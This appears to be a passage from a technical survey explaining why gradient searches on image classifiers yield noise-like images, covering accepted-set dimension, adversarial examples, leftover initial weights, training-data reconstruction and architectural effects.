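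The chosen images were noisy, but all had features that resembled the right digit. Pearce and colleagues explain this by describing a deep network as a filter. Its later layers respond to the features that distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar image usually contains few of those features or an odd combination of them. The last layer's activations are then weak or unusual, which lowers the network's confidence.

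This doesn't contradict the Wang–Landau results, because the space of 9 × 9 images is so much smaller than the space of full-size MNIST images. A random black-and-white 9 × 9 image matches any given digit in about 40 of its 81 pixels. The best of 134 million draws should match in about 65, or 80%, which is enough for the digit to begin to show. With 784 black-and-white pixels, as many as in an MNIST image, the best of the same number of draws would match in only about 60%. Random drawing can therefore find images close to digits at 9 × 9 pixels but not at MNIST's full size.

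The experiment also ranked images by confidence, and digit-like images can rank first even when the network is very confident about ordinary noise, as the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy was. The experiment drew images at random without any search, and a gradient search can find high-confidence images that random drawing would never reach.

Pearce and colleagues suspected that deeper networks would filter more strongly, since their later layers respond to larger parts of the image. To test this with ordinary datasets instead of random images, they trained networks of different depths on MNIST and measured how well the networks' confidence separated MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing. They then swapped the two datasets. Both times, accuracy soon stopped improving with depth, but the separation kept improving. Depth thus helped the networks be less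 confident about images from an unfamiliar dataset. The test didn't cover noise or inputs found by searching for high confidence.

### How many dimensions the accepted set has

Wang–Landau sampling is too slow for large networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used a method that scales better. For each class, they measured the dimension of the set of images that the network assigns to that class with a probability of at least 0.9. They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold". They collected up to a million images from each set by running threshold searches from uniform random pixels and clipping the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 after every step.

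Their main measure is the participation ratio. Compute the covariance matrix of the collected images. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the main directions in which the images differ, and the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the images vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio. For example, three directions with variances 10, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 144/102, or about 1.4.

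For an ordinary convolutional network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, the accepted sets had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 3,060, while the real photographs of each class had a ratio of about 10. A second measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for photographs and 500 for the accepted sets. The 500 is a lower bound because this measure requires enormous numbers of samples in high dimensions. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, the accepted sets of an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs.

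CLIP gives the same result, although it is trained to match images with captions and has no fixed classes. It turns an image and a text into two vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. Salvatore and colleagues accepted an image for a prompt if the similarity was at least 0.6, although real photographs typically score only about 0.3 on simple prompts and white noise about 0.25. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio of the accepted set was above 135,000. As a control they used a prompt of random letters, for which no natural images exist. The dimension of its accepted set was statistically indistinguishable from the others, so the high dimension doesn't depend on what a prompt means. The accepted images looked like noise for every prompt.

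RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had accepted sets with lower participation ratios. The most robust networks averaged about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the figure for photographs. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend.

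A few of the images from robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer looked like their classes, and the accepted sets of these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a second network, with 60.04% robust accuracy, the dog and horse samples were recognisable, and their classes had ratios of about 300. A third, with 43.21%, produced only unrecognisable images, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Samples from robust ImageNet classifiers showed textures and parts of objects.

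Even the robust networks' samples didn't vary the way photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues compared the directions along which the samples varied most with the corresponding directions for real photographs, and the two matched barely better than chance. Photographs vary mostly in coarse patterns and little in fine detail. Samples from the ordinary network varied about equally in both, like white noise, and samples from robust networks fell in between.

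Salvatore and colleagues concluded that accepted sets fill most of image space, and that adversarial examples exist because any photograph therefore lies close to the accepted set of every wrong class. They illustrated the idea with random ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, roughly the same as to another random image, but only about 50 to a full-dimensional ellipsoid.

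### How much the starting image decides

The searches that collected these images started from noise and stopped when they reached the threshold. If a search moves only a little before it stops, its result is the starting noise plus a small change. A collection of such results has the dimension of the noise, regardless of the shape of the set the classifier accepts.

For n images of independent random pixels, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/n), slightly below D because a finite sample makes some directions look more variable than others. For a million noise images of CIFAR-10's size, this formula gives 3,063, and the accepted sets had ratios of about 3,060. For ImageNet it gives about 131,000, and the images accepted by the ResNet-50 had a ratio of just over 130,000. The accepted images therefore had practically the same participation ratio as unfiltered noise.

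The ratio depends on the starting images and the stopping rule. If every search had begun from the same grey image, plain gradient ascent would have returned the same result each time, leaving no variation to measure. Images of a single random colour vary along only three directions, so searches that started from them and moved very little would give a ratio close to three. Erhan and colleagues found that when they ran the search to a maximum, most starting images led to roughly the same pattern, so little of the starting noise can have survived.

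The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People would still recognise a cat under faint noise, which varies along all 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people accept as cats has many more dimensions than a collection of clean photographs. Faint noise hardly affects the participation ratio, but it raises dimension estimates based on nearest neighbours.

But the short search distances support Salvatore and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples without any estimate of dimension. For the ordinary network, the squared distance from a random noise image to the accepted image that the search found was close to zero on average over the ten classes, compared with about 512 between two random noise images. A typical noise image therefore has a close neighbour that the network confidently classifies as a cat and another that it classifies as a truck. The distances were slightly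 shorter still when the searches started from photographs of other classes.

Each accepted set may still fill only a small part of the space. An image can't have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten sets don't overlap and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space. A set can come close to every point while filling very little, as a stack of thin sheets can in a room. In the Wang–Landau experiment, the images that the network classified as "one" were an extremely small share of the total.

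Starting from noise doesn't force the participation ratio up to 3,000, because the same kind of search on the robust networks also started from noise and gave a ratio of about 250. These searches travelled much further, to a squared distance of about 600, so they could replace most of the starting noise. But this means the dimension and the distance are not independent evidence, because a search that travels further will usually keep less of the noise it started with.

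The 0.9 confidence threshold was also harder to reach for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, while robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs that they classify correctly. For robust networks, the search therefore had to find images that they classify more confidently than most real photographs. This may explain some of the drop from 3,060 to 250. Robust training also changes the gradients that the search follows, and the search succeeded on some robust networks only with added noise or momentum.

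An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), estimates the dimension of the accepted set without using the spread of the starting noise. It relies on the fact that two flat sets in a D-dimensional space usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. Fort and colleagues took a training photograph of some other class, chose d random directions, and searched for an image of the target class by changing the photograph only along those directions. They increased d until the search typically reached a target-class probability of 50%. The dimension of the accepted set is then about D minus that d.

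For every class of CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet had accepted sets of more than 3,000 dimensions. Changing a photograph along fewer than 72 random directions, out of 3,072, was therefore enough to make the network class it as something else. Fort and colleagues found that the choice of starting distribution had no effect, so the result doesn't depend on starting from noise. Their measure of dimension also rises when a set is wide or close to the starting image, but it confirms that the accepted sets are easy to reach from almost anywhere.

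Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend. Larger training sets and wider networks gave accepted sets of higher dimension, while training on randomly shuffled labels, which leaves a network unable to generalise, lowered the dimension. Networks with higher-dimensional sets were also more robust to random noise and common kinds of image damage. The one exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

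Both trends can be right because random damage and deliberate attacks are different tests. A network whose "cat" region extends widely around real cats will tolerate random noise well, but that region may also pass close to photographs of dogs. A high-dimensional accepted set is therefore not a sign that a network has failed to generalise to new photographs, and among ordinarily trained networks, better classifiers tend to have larger sets.

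## How do the initial weights affect what is sampled?

Training can leave part of a fully connected network's random initial weights unchanged. This part doesn't affect how the network classifies its training images, but it does affect the input gradient, so a gradient search adds some of the initial randomness to the image. Starting from smaller weights reduces this part, and so does weight decay (L2 regularisation), which penalises large weights. If training removes the initial weights, or the learned part becomes much larger than them, the weights become combinations of the training examples. Researchers have used this to reconstruct training images from a classifier.

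### Weights that training never changes

Take a network with one output and one hidden layer of m neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

The vector w_i holds neuron i's weights, one for each pixel, and σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sign of N(x) decides between two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. For a training image x, the gradient of the loss L with respect to w_i is

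$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = L'\big(y N(x)\big)\; y\, u_i\, \sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\; x$$

Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so each training step adds to w_i a multiple of one training image or a weighted sum of several. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, as the corner pixels of MNIST are, its weight never changes. More generally, the part of w_i orthogonal to the subspace spanned by the training images keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

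The input gradient is a sum over the active neurons, meaning those with w_i · x above zero:

$$\nabla_x N(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} u_i\, w_i$$

The gradient with respect to the image contains the sum of the leftover parts of the initial weights, which is a random pattern. Gradient ascent adds a little of this pattern to the image at every step. The pattern can't be detected from test accuracy, because test images from the same subspace as the training images have no component along it.

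He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, demonstrated this on an MNIST classifier with 98.14% test accuracy. They altered the first-layer weights along the direction in which the digits vary least, where the variance is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the direction of greatest variation. The network's output for a picture of a "2" changed only when they also moved the picture in the same direction as the weights.

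*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) states the general rule that if the inputs to a weight matrix lie on some surface, the weight directions orthogonal to the span of that surface have no effect on the loss. The span can be much larger than the surface. A circle is one-dimensional, but it spans a plane. Data can therefore lie on a low-dimensional curved manifold, as the manifold hypothesis says, and still span the whole input space, in which case no weight direction is guaranteed to be without effect on the loss.

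### How large the leftover gradient is

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of the leftover pattern for the network above. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, where d is the number of pixels and ℓ is the number of unused directions. Each first-layer weight is initially drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights u_i are set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed. The network is trained on two-class cross-entropy by gradient descent, using either all the data or random batches. They made no assumptions about the number of training images or their arrangement within the subspace.

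At any point x₀ in the data subspace, with probability at least 1 − e^{−ℓ/16}, the part of the input gradient orthogonal to the subspace has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where k is the number of neurons active at x₀. The fraction k/m appears because inactive neurons contribute nothing to the gradient, and ℓ/d is the share of directions that the data don't use.

The proof begins by rotating the space so that the data are nonzero only in the first d − ℓ coordinates. The last ℓ coordinates of every w_i then keep their initial values. These values don't affect training or which neurons are active at x₀, since x₀ is also zero in those coordinates. The leftover gradient is therefore a sum of k independent Gaussian vectors, each with ℓ coordinates of variance 1/(md). Its squared length averages kℓ/(md) and, by a standard inequality, rarely falls below half of that.

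MNIST gives a sense of the numbers. It has d = 784 pixels, and Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions hold 95% of its variance. If the other 631 directions were completely unused and half of the neurons were active, the bound would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 631}{2 \times 784}} \approx 0.45$$

A step of length 1 in the right unused direction would then change the output by about 0.45. If the gradient stayed the same, an output of 3 would fall to zero within a distance of about 7. For comparison, an image has a length of about 28 in the theory's scaling, where pixel values are around 1. The theorem bounds the gradient only in the unused directions, but how noisy a search looks also depends on the size of the gradient inside the data subspace.

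MNIST fits the assumption only roughly, because the other 631 directions still hold 5% of the variance. Training changes the weights in those directions, but slowly. In linear regression, the number of gradient descent steps needed to fit the weights along a direction is proportional to 1/v, where v is the variance of the data in that direction. He et al. proved a similar result for deep linear networks. The 631 directions have on average about 80 times less variance than the main 153, so by this reasoning a long training run would change the weights in many of them. The figure of 0.45 is therefore an illustration of the theorem, not a measurement of a real MNIST network.

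Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single fixed pattern, when scaled to suit the point, can flip the network's answer at every point of the data subspace. The pattern is a signed sum of the leftover parts of all the neurons, so it is made entirely of initial noise. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which with 631 unused directions allows at most three hidden neurons. They describe this condition as a limitation of their technique. The bound on the pattern's size is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and contribute against the current answer, the bound is about 50 times the network's output. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the pattern's size scales in high dimensions.

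Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes made for one network often work on others. Networks that start from independent random weights have unrelated leftover noise, so a change built from one network's noise should have little effect on another. Leftover noise therefore can't fully explain adversarial examples, and something the networks learned from the data must also contribute.

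### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the initial weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the leftover gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. In the MNIST illustration, the leftover gradient is between 0.45 and 0.90 with the standard choice of 1/√d. Reducing β to 1/(d√2), about 0.0009, lowers the upper limit to 0.023.

Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. The loss exerts no pull on the leftover part, so the penalty is the only thing that changes it. With step size η and penalty strength λ, it shrinks by the same factor at every step, and after T steps

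$$\hat w_i^{(T)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, \hat w_i^{(0)}$$

where ŵ_i is the leftover part of w_i. In one of their experiments, Melamed and colleagues used η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005. At that rate the leftovers halve about every 6,900 steps.

That experiment had seven training points on a line in the plane and a network with 100 hidden neurons. With ordinary initial weights, the boundary between the classes ran close to the line, so a small step off the line changed the predicted class. Dividing the initial weights by three moved the boundary much farther away in that direction, and weight decay had a similar effect. They trained both layers, so the result doesn't depend on fixing the output weights, as the theory does. Five-layer networks behaved the same way.

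They then trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits, after projecting the digits onto their 32 main directions so that the data lay exactly in a subspace. For 200 random points, they measured how far an attack had to move the input to change the network's answer. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased this distance for attacks confined to the unused directions and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the data subspace, as one would expect if only the weights left over from initialization in the unused directions had changed.

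He et al. also proved that a suitable weight decay penalty makes the leftover weights decay to zero, but they suggest that weight decay "may reduce the reliability" of a ReLU classifier, at least when the data manifold is nearly flat. In their experiment, a stronger penalty made the output vary less in the unused directions but raised both training and test error.

The two groups measured different things. He and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a smooth numerical function, a sum of sine waves, so any shrinking of the weights that fit this function shows up as error. Their penalty applied to every weight. Melamed and colleagues studied classification, where halving every output leaves all the answers unchanged, and they trained each of their toy networks until it classified every point by a set margin. A penalty strong enough to spoil the fit would have kept a network from reaching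 that margin. Both groups found that weight decay removes leftover noise. He and colleagues warn that a strong penalty reduces accuracy, but they did not test this on a classifier.

In a deep network, later layers multiply whatever the first layer passes on. For deep linear networks, He and colleagues showed that the network's overall weight on directions the data don't use can grow during training, even though the leftovers in the first layer stay fixed. This happens when the weights start small and already point roughly towards the solution. The weight on the directions the data use grows at least as fast, so the unused directions don't gain relative weight.

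One can also add noise to the training images so that no direction is unused. The network then learns to give the same output when an image moves off the data subspace. He et al. found that this takes a lot of data. In their ReLU networks, the squared variation in the unused directions fell roughly as 1/N^0.4, where N is the number of training examples. Cutting it tenfold would take about 300 times as much data, compared with ten times as much in a linear network. The noise also blurs the directions that matter, making the fit less accurate.

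None of these remedies would by itself make a sampler produce digits. If the leftover weights are zero, the network's output doesn't depend on the unused directions, so its gradient there is zero. A search that starts from random pixels then adds no noise in those directions, but it doesn't remove the noise already there, because that would take a gradient pointing back towards the data. Even inside the data subspace, the gradient comes from a loss that doesn't reward realistic images.

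### When training outgrows the initial weights

Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by making its weights larger. The leftover part stays the same size, so its share of the weights shrinks towards zero. Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, who built on their work, showed where the weights end up in two-class ReLU networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

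Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights of such a network grow forever, but their direction settles. After rescaling, they satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for a particular problem: find the smallest weights for which y_i N(x_i) is at least 1 on every training example. These are conditions that any well-behaved optimum must meet, although weights that meet them need not be optimal. The most important one is

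$$\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

where θ is the list of all the weights. The number α_i is zero unless example i lies on the margin, which means that y_i N(x_i) is exactly 1. The weights are then determined by the examples closest to the decision boundary, and the initial values have dropped out.

For the two-layer network, this equation makes every w_i a weighted sum of training images. Substituting it into the input gradient gives

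$$\nabla_x N(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, c_i(x)\, x_i$$

where c_i(x) is the sum of u_j² over the neurons j that are active on both x and x_i. The gradient adds up training images of one class and subtracts those of the other, giving more weight to images that activate the same neurons as x. It contains no initial noise, but a blend of many images needn't look like any of them.

Real training runs stop well short of this limit. As the outputs grow, the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially, and Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the outputs on the margin reach about (log d)². Noise can therefore remain in a network that has fitted its training data perfectly. Weight decay leads to a similar equation without infinite growth. Where the penalty and the loss balance, θ equals a weighted sum of the gradients ∇_θ N(x_i), with the largest coefficients on the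 examples the network fits least well.

### Reconstructing training images from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, treated the KKT equation as a puzzle in which θ is known and the training images are not. They started with m random candidate images, at least twice as many as there were training images, and gave half of them each label. Then they adjusted the candidates and the numbers α_i to minimise

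$$\Big\| \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(x_i) \Big\|^2$$

plus a penalty on negative α_i and a penalty on pixel values outside the legal range. The puzzle looks solvable because the equation holds for each weight separately. Their MNIST network had about 1.8 million weights, and 1,000 candidate images have fewer than 0.8 million unknown pixels.

Haim and colleagues trained one classifier to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and another to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, each on 500 images. Both were fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The researchers initialized the first layer's weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴, a few hundred times smaller than usual, and trained for a million passes over the data, until the loss was below 10⁻⁶. Test accuracy reached 88.0% on MNIST and 77.6% on CIFAR-10. From each network, they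 recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly the same pictures.

They also ran ordinary searches on the same networks, starting from random images and raising or lowering the output, and examined the first-layer weights directly. For a simpler comparison, they repeated all this on a network trained on 20 points around a circle.

| Method | Points on the circle | MNIST and CIFAR-10 images |
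|---|---|---|
| Search for high or low outputs | 7 of 20 | Noisy or blurred averages of a class |
| Look at the first-layer weights | Mostly the right directions, at unknown distances | At most 3 or 4 weights resemble a training image |
| Solve the KKT equation | All 20 | Dozens of training images |

We would expect the blurred averages if the input gradient is a blend of training images. The network contains the information needed to separate the blend, but a search for high outputs doesn't extract it. The KKT method uses the derivative of the output with respect to every weight, so it needs the network's weights and not just its outputs. Haim and colleagues note that an attacker who can only query a network might first recover its weights by other means. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows that queries alone are enough to reconstruct the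 training data of kernel methods, which predict by comparing an input with stored training examples.

With standard initial weights, Haim and colleagues reported reconstructions only for training sets of 10 and 50 images. These were of lower quality, although some still correlated with training images. Reconstruction was harder with larger training sets and difficult with convolutional networks. Good reconstructions came almost entirely from images on the margin, so even perfect reconstructions would overrepresent examples near the decision boundary. Many candidates ended as noise, and Haim and colleagues picked out the good ones by comparing the candidates with the real training set.

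In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) removed the need for that comparison by running the reconstruction many times and looking for clusters of similar candidates. They worked with large photographs but attacked a small network. A pretrained network such as CLIP first turned each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer was trained on 100 of these lists with weight decay. Most of the classifiers were over 95% accurate on new images. Oz and colleagues recovered many of the lists and then searched for images that matched them. This search relied on an image prior or, for CLIP, a separate image generator, so the pictures' natural look doesn't come from the classifier's weights alone.

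Another extension, by Loo and colleagues in 2023, covers very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. It uses the weights from before and after training to subtract the initial noise. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that all these attacks work only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple fully connected networks. It uses the KKT equation for the easier task of identifying which images in a given pool belonged to the training set.

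It is still unclear why the method finds real training images. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the KKT equation usually has many other solutions. Suppose a direction v is orthogonal to all the training images. The first-layer weights are then orthogonal to v too, so moving an image along v activates the same neurons. One can replace a training image x with two copies, one moved forwards along v and one moved backwards, and choose their α values so that the movements cancel in the sum. The equation still holds, however far the copies are from x. Directions like v, along which an ordinary network keeps random noise from its initial weights, therefore make the training data ambiguous here.

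In practice, prior knowledge, such as the legal range of pixel values, rules out the distant solutions. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 points from a sphere of radius 1 and started the candidates on spheres of various radii. Every run fitted the KKT equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from 1. When they added 5 to every pixel value of the CIFAR-10 training images without adjusting the attack, it failed completely.

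Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes reconstruction less reliable, because a network closer to the KKT limit allows alternative solutions that are farther from the truth. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions, but their attack used the known range of pixel values, and Refael and colleagues' argument concerns attacks without such knowledge. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still calls the theory incomplete and warns that weak priors don't guarantee recovery of the true samples, while *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) offers guarantees for networks of finite width.

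### Training a generator from a classifier alone

In *Generator Born from Classifier*, Yu and Wang (2023) tried to obtain a distribution rather than a list of reconstructed images. They trained an image generator from a classifier's weights, without any of the classifier's training data. The generator turns random noise and a class label into an image. It was trained so that the KKT equation would hold on average over the images it produced, with a second network supplying the values of α. Another term in the loss kept every generated image close to the margin. Yu and Wang relied on a later version of the theorem that also covers several classes, bias terms and normalisation layers.

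Yu and Wang used a classifier trained on 500 MNIST digits, 50 of each digit, and classifiers trained on 100 celebrity faces each, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The generators produced recognisable digits and faces, helped by an image prior that penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to reduce noise. In another test, they trained one classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and another on 5 to 9, and a single generator learned to produce all ten digits from the two sets of weights.

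Yu and Wang showed their results as pictures, each next to the most similar training image. With 50 training images per class, these pictures don't show whether a generator has learned how digits vary or just repeats the training set. Their two-dimensional example suggests repetition. They trained two classifiers, each on half of a set of 18 points around a circle. Each classifier assigned classes to regions extending well beyond its own points, but the samples from the matching generators stayed close to the training points.

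## How does the network's architecture affect what is sampled?

A network's architecture determines how its gradient spreads over the pixels, so some of the noise in a gradient search doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Convolution ties the gradients of nearby pixels together, unlike a fully connected layer. Strides and max pooling add fine patterns to the gradient, which the search copies into the image. But architecture is probably not the main reason that searches fail, because researchers have inverted a classifier exactly, without any search, and still found images unrelated to the class the network assigned to them.

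### The gradient of each kind of layer

A fully connected layer computes sums a_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j over all the pixels x_j. Write δ_i for the derivative of the chosen output f with respect to a_i. The chain rule then gives the gradient at pixel j:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i W_{ij}\, \delta_i$$

The gradient at each pixel uses that pixel's own column of the weight matrix. In an untrained network the columns are independent random numbers, so the gradients of adjacent pixels are nearly unrelated and the whole gradient looks like static. The layer doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so if one shuffled the pixels of every training image in the same way, the network would learn just as well and its gradients would be shuffled too. Any smoothness after training comes from the training images, since each training step adds multiples of them to the weights.

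A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, the kernel, across the image. In one dimension, with a kernel of K weights, it computes a_p = Σ_k w_k x_{p+k}, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k w_k\, \delta_{j-k}$$

The backward pass places a copy of the kernel at every position, scales each copy by the δ at that position, and sums the copies. The gradient at a pixel depends on only K nearby values of δ, and adjacent pixels share all but one of these values.

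This makes the gradient locally structured, but not necessarily smooth. If the δ values are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the gradients of adjacent pixels is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k w_{k+1}}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For the blurring kernel (1, 1, 1), the correlation between adjacent pixels is +2/3. For the kernel (1, −2, 1), which picks out thin lines, it is −2/3, so adjacent pixels tend to get opposite signs. With random weights, the correlation averages zero. Convolution alone therefore doesn't guarantee realistic samples. In the Wang–Landau experiments on MNIST, the fully connected network had much higher precision than the small convolutional one.

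A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each patch by the same matrix, which acts as a fully connected layer within the patch. In ViT-B/16, a patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels holds 768 numbers and the matrix turns them into 768 others, so the first layer need not rule out any pattern within a patch. This layer does not link pixels on opposite sides of a patch border, so any link between them has to come from the learned weights and the later layers.

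### Strides and pooling

Most convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through them. One way to do this is to move the kernel two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). With a kernel of three weights, the backward pass then adds two terms at every even-numbered pixel (w₀ and w₂, each times a δ) and one at every odd-numbered pixel (w₁ times a δ). In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four terms and others only one.

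Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboard patterns in generated images to this uneven overlap, which arises whenever the kernel size isn't a multiple of the stride. Generative networks often enlarge an image with the same operation that a classifier's backward pass performs, so the pattern can also appear in a classifier's gradient. Making the kernel size a multiple of the stride evens out the overlap, although the learned weights can still produce a checkerboard.

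Odena and colleagues also found that such patterns can pass from a gradient into images. In a generative adversarial network, an image generator learns from the gradient of a discriminator, a second network that tells generated images from real ones. The generator they used was built neither to encourage nor to suppress checkerboards. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels, but without the stride the pattern was very mild. In DeepDream, which runs gradient ascent on a classifier, shifting the image slightly before each step reduced the artefacts because the pattern then fell on different pixels each time. They presented these results as pictures, without measurements.

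Max pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps the largest value in each small block. Its backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position, whereas average pooling shares the gradient equally across the block. Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused the less regular fine noise they saw alongside the checkerboards.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) took the Fourier transform of the gradient at each layer, which splits it into coarse and fine patterns, and measured how quickly its strength falls as the patterns get finer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the share of fine patterns jumped each time the gradient passed back through max pooling towards the pixels. An untrained ResNet-50 had the same profile, so training had not caused the jumps. A version that used average pooling instead of both max pooling and strided convolutions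 had far less fine detail in its gradient, though some remained.

In the same measurement on VGG16, an older convolutional network without skip connections, the gradient had slightly more fine detail in the untrained network than in the trained one, so training seems to smooth the gradient a little. Max pooling with a stride of 1, which doesn't shrink the image, added less fine detail than a stride of 2, and a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2.

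These patterns are part of the network's true derivative, although people often call them artefacts. Muzellec and colleagues found that a gradient without its fine patterns predicts changes in the output around an image almost as well as the full gradient. A gradient search, however, moves along the full gradient. A small step ε∇f raises the classifier's output by about ε‖∇f‖², and this squared length is the sum of the contributions from all frequencies. Fine patterns that make up half of the squared length therefore account for half of the rise, even though they have no meaning to a person.

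### Depth and skip connections

Strides and pooling affect how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel, and depth can affect how it varies from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of depth in ReLU networks with random initial weights. Their simplest networks took one number and returned one number, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and its value at one input no longer helped to predict its value at the next.

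A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter of the layer's neurons are active for both inputs. Each layer then halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, so after L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L.

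A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, creating a path that bypasses the layer. Every input shares this bypass, which raises the correlation. The table gives the theoretical results. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's inputs to a standard mean and spread, and β is a factor that shrinks what each layer adds to the bypass.

| Untrained network | How the correlation falls with depth L | At 100 layers |
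|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2^L | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)^L | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 1 | Roughly as 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | Roughly as 1/√L | 0.7 |

The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers with CIFAR-10 photographs as inputs. Without skip connections, adding layers soon made the gradients for different photographs almost as unrelated as random vectors. With skip connections and β = 0.1, the gradients still had clear structure at 50 layers.

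"White noise" here describes how the gradient varies between inputs, so the gradient at any one input could still be a smooth picture. But if the gradient pointed in an unrelated direction after each step of a gradient search, 100 steps would move the image only about 10 step lengths from its start, instead of up to 100.

The analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect, so how much of this applies to trained classifiers is unclear. Shattered gradients can't be the main cause of noise-like samples, because the ResNets in earlier sections have skip connections and searches on them still end in noise.

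### An untrained network that prefers natural images

Convolution has a much more helpful effect in a network that produces images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, took a convolutional generator with about two million random weights θ and gave it a fixed input z of random numbers. They then adjusted the weights by gradient descent until its output f_θ(z) matched a single target image x₀, minimising

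$$\| f_\theta(z) - x_0 \|^2$$

One experiment fitted a generator to each of four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The generator fitted the original and noisy photographs much faster than the shuffled photograph or the pure noise. The shuffled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed between those two must come from the arrangement of the pixels. As the network had seen no other images, only its architecture could have favoured the natural arrangement.

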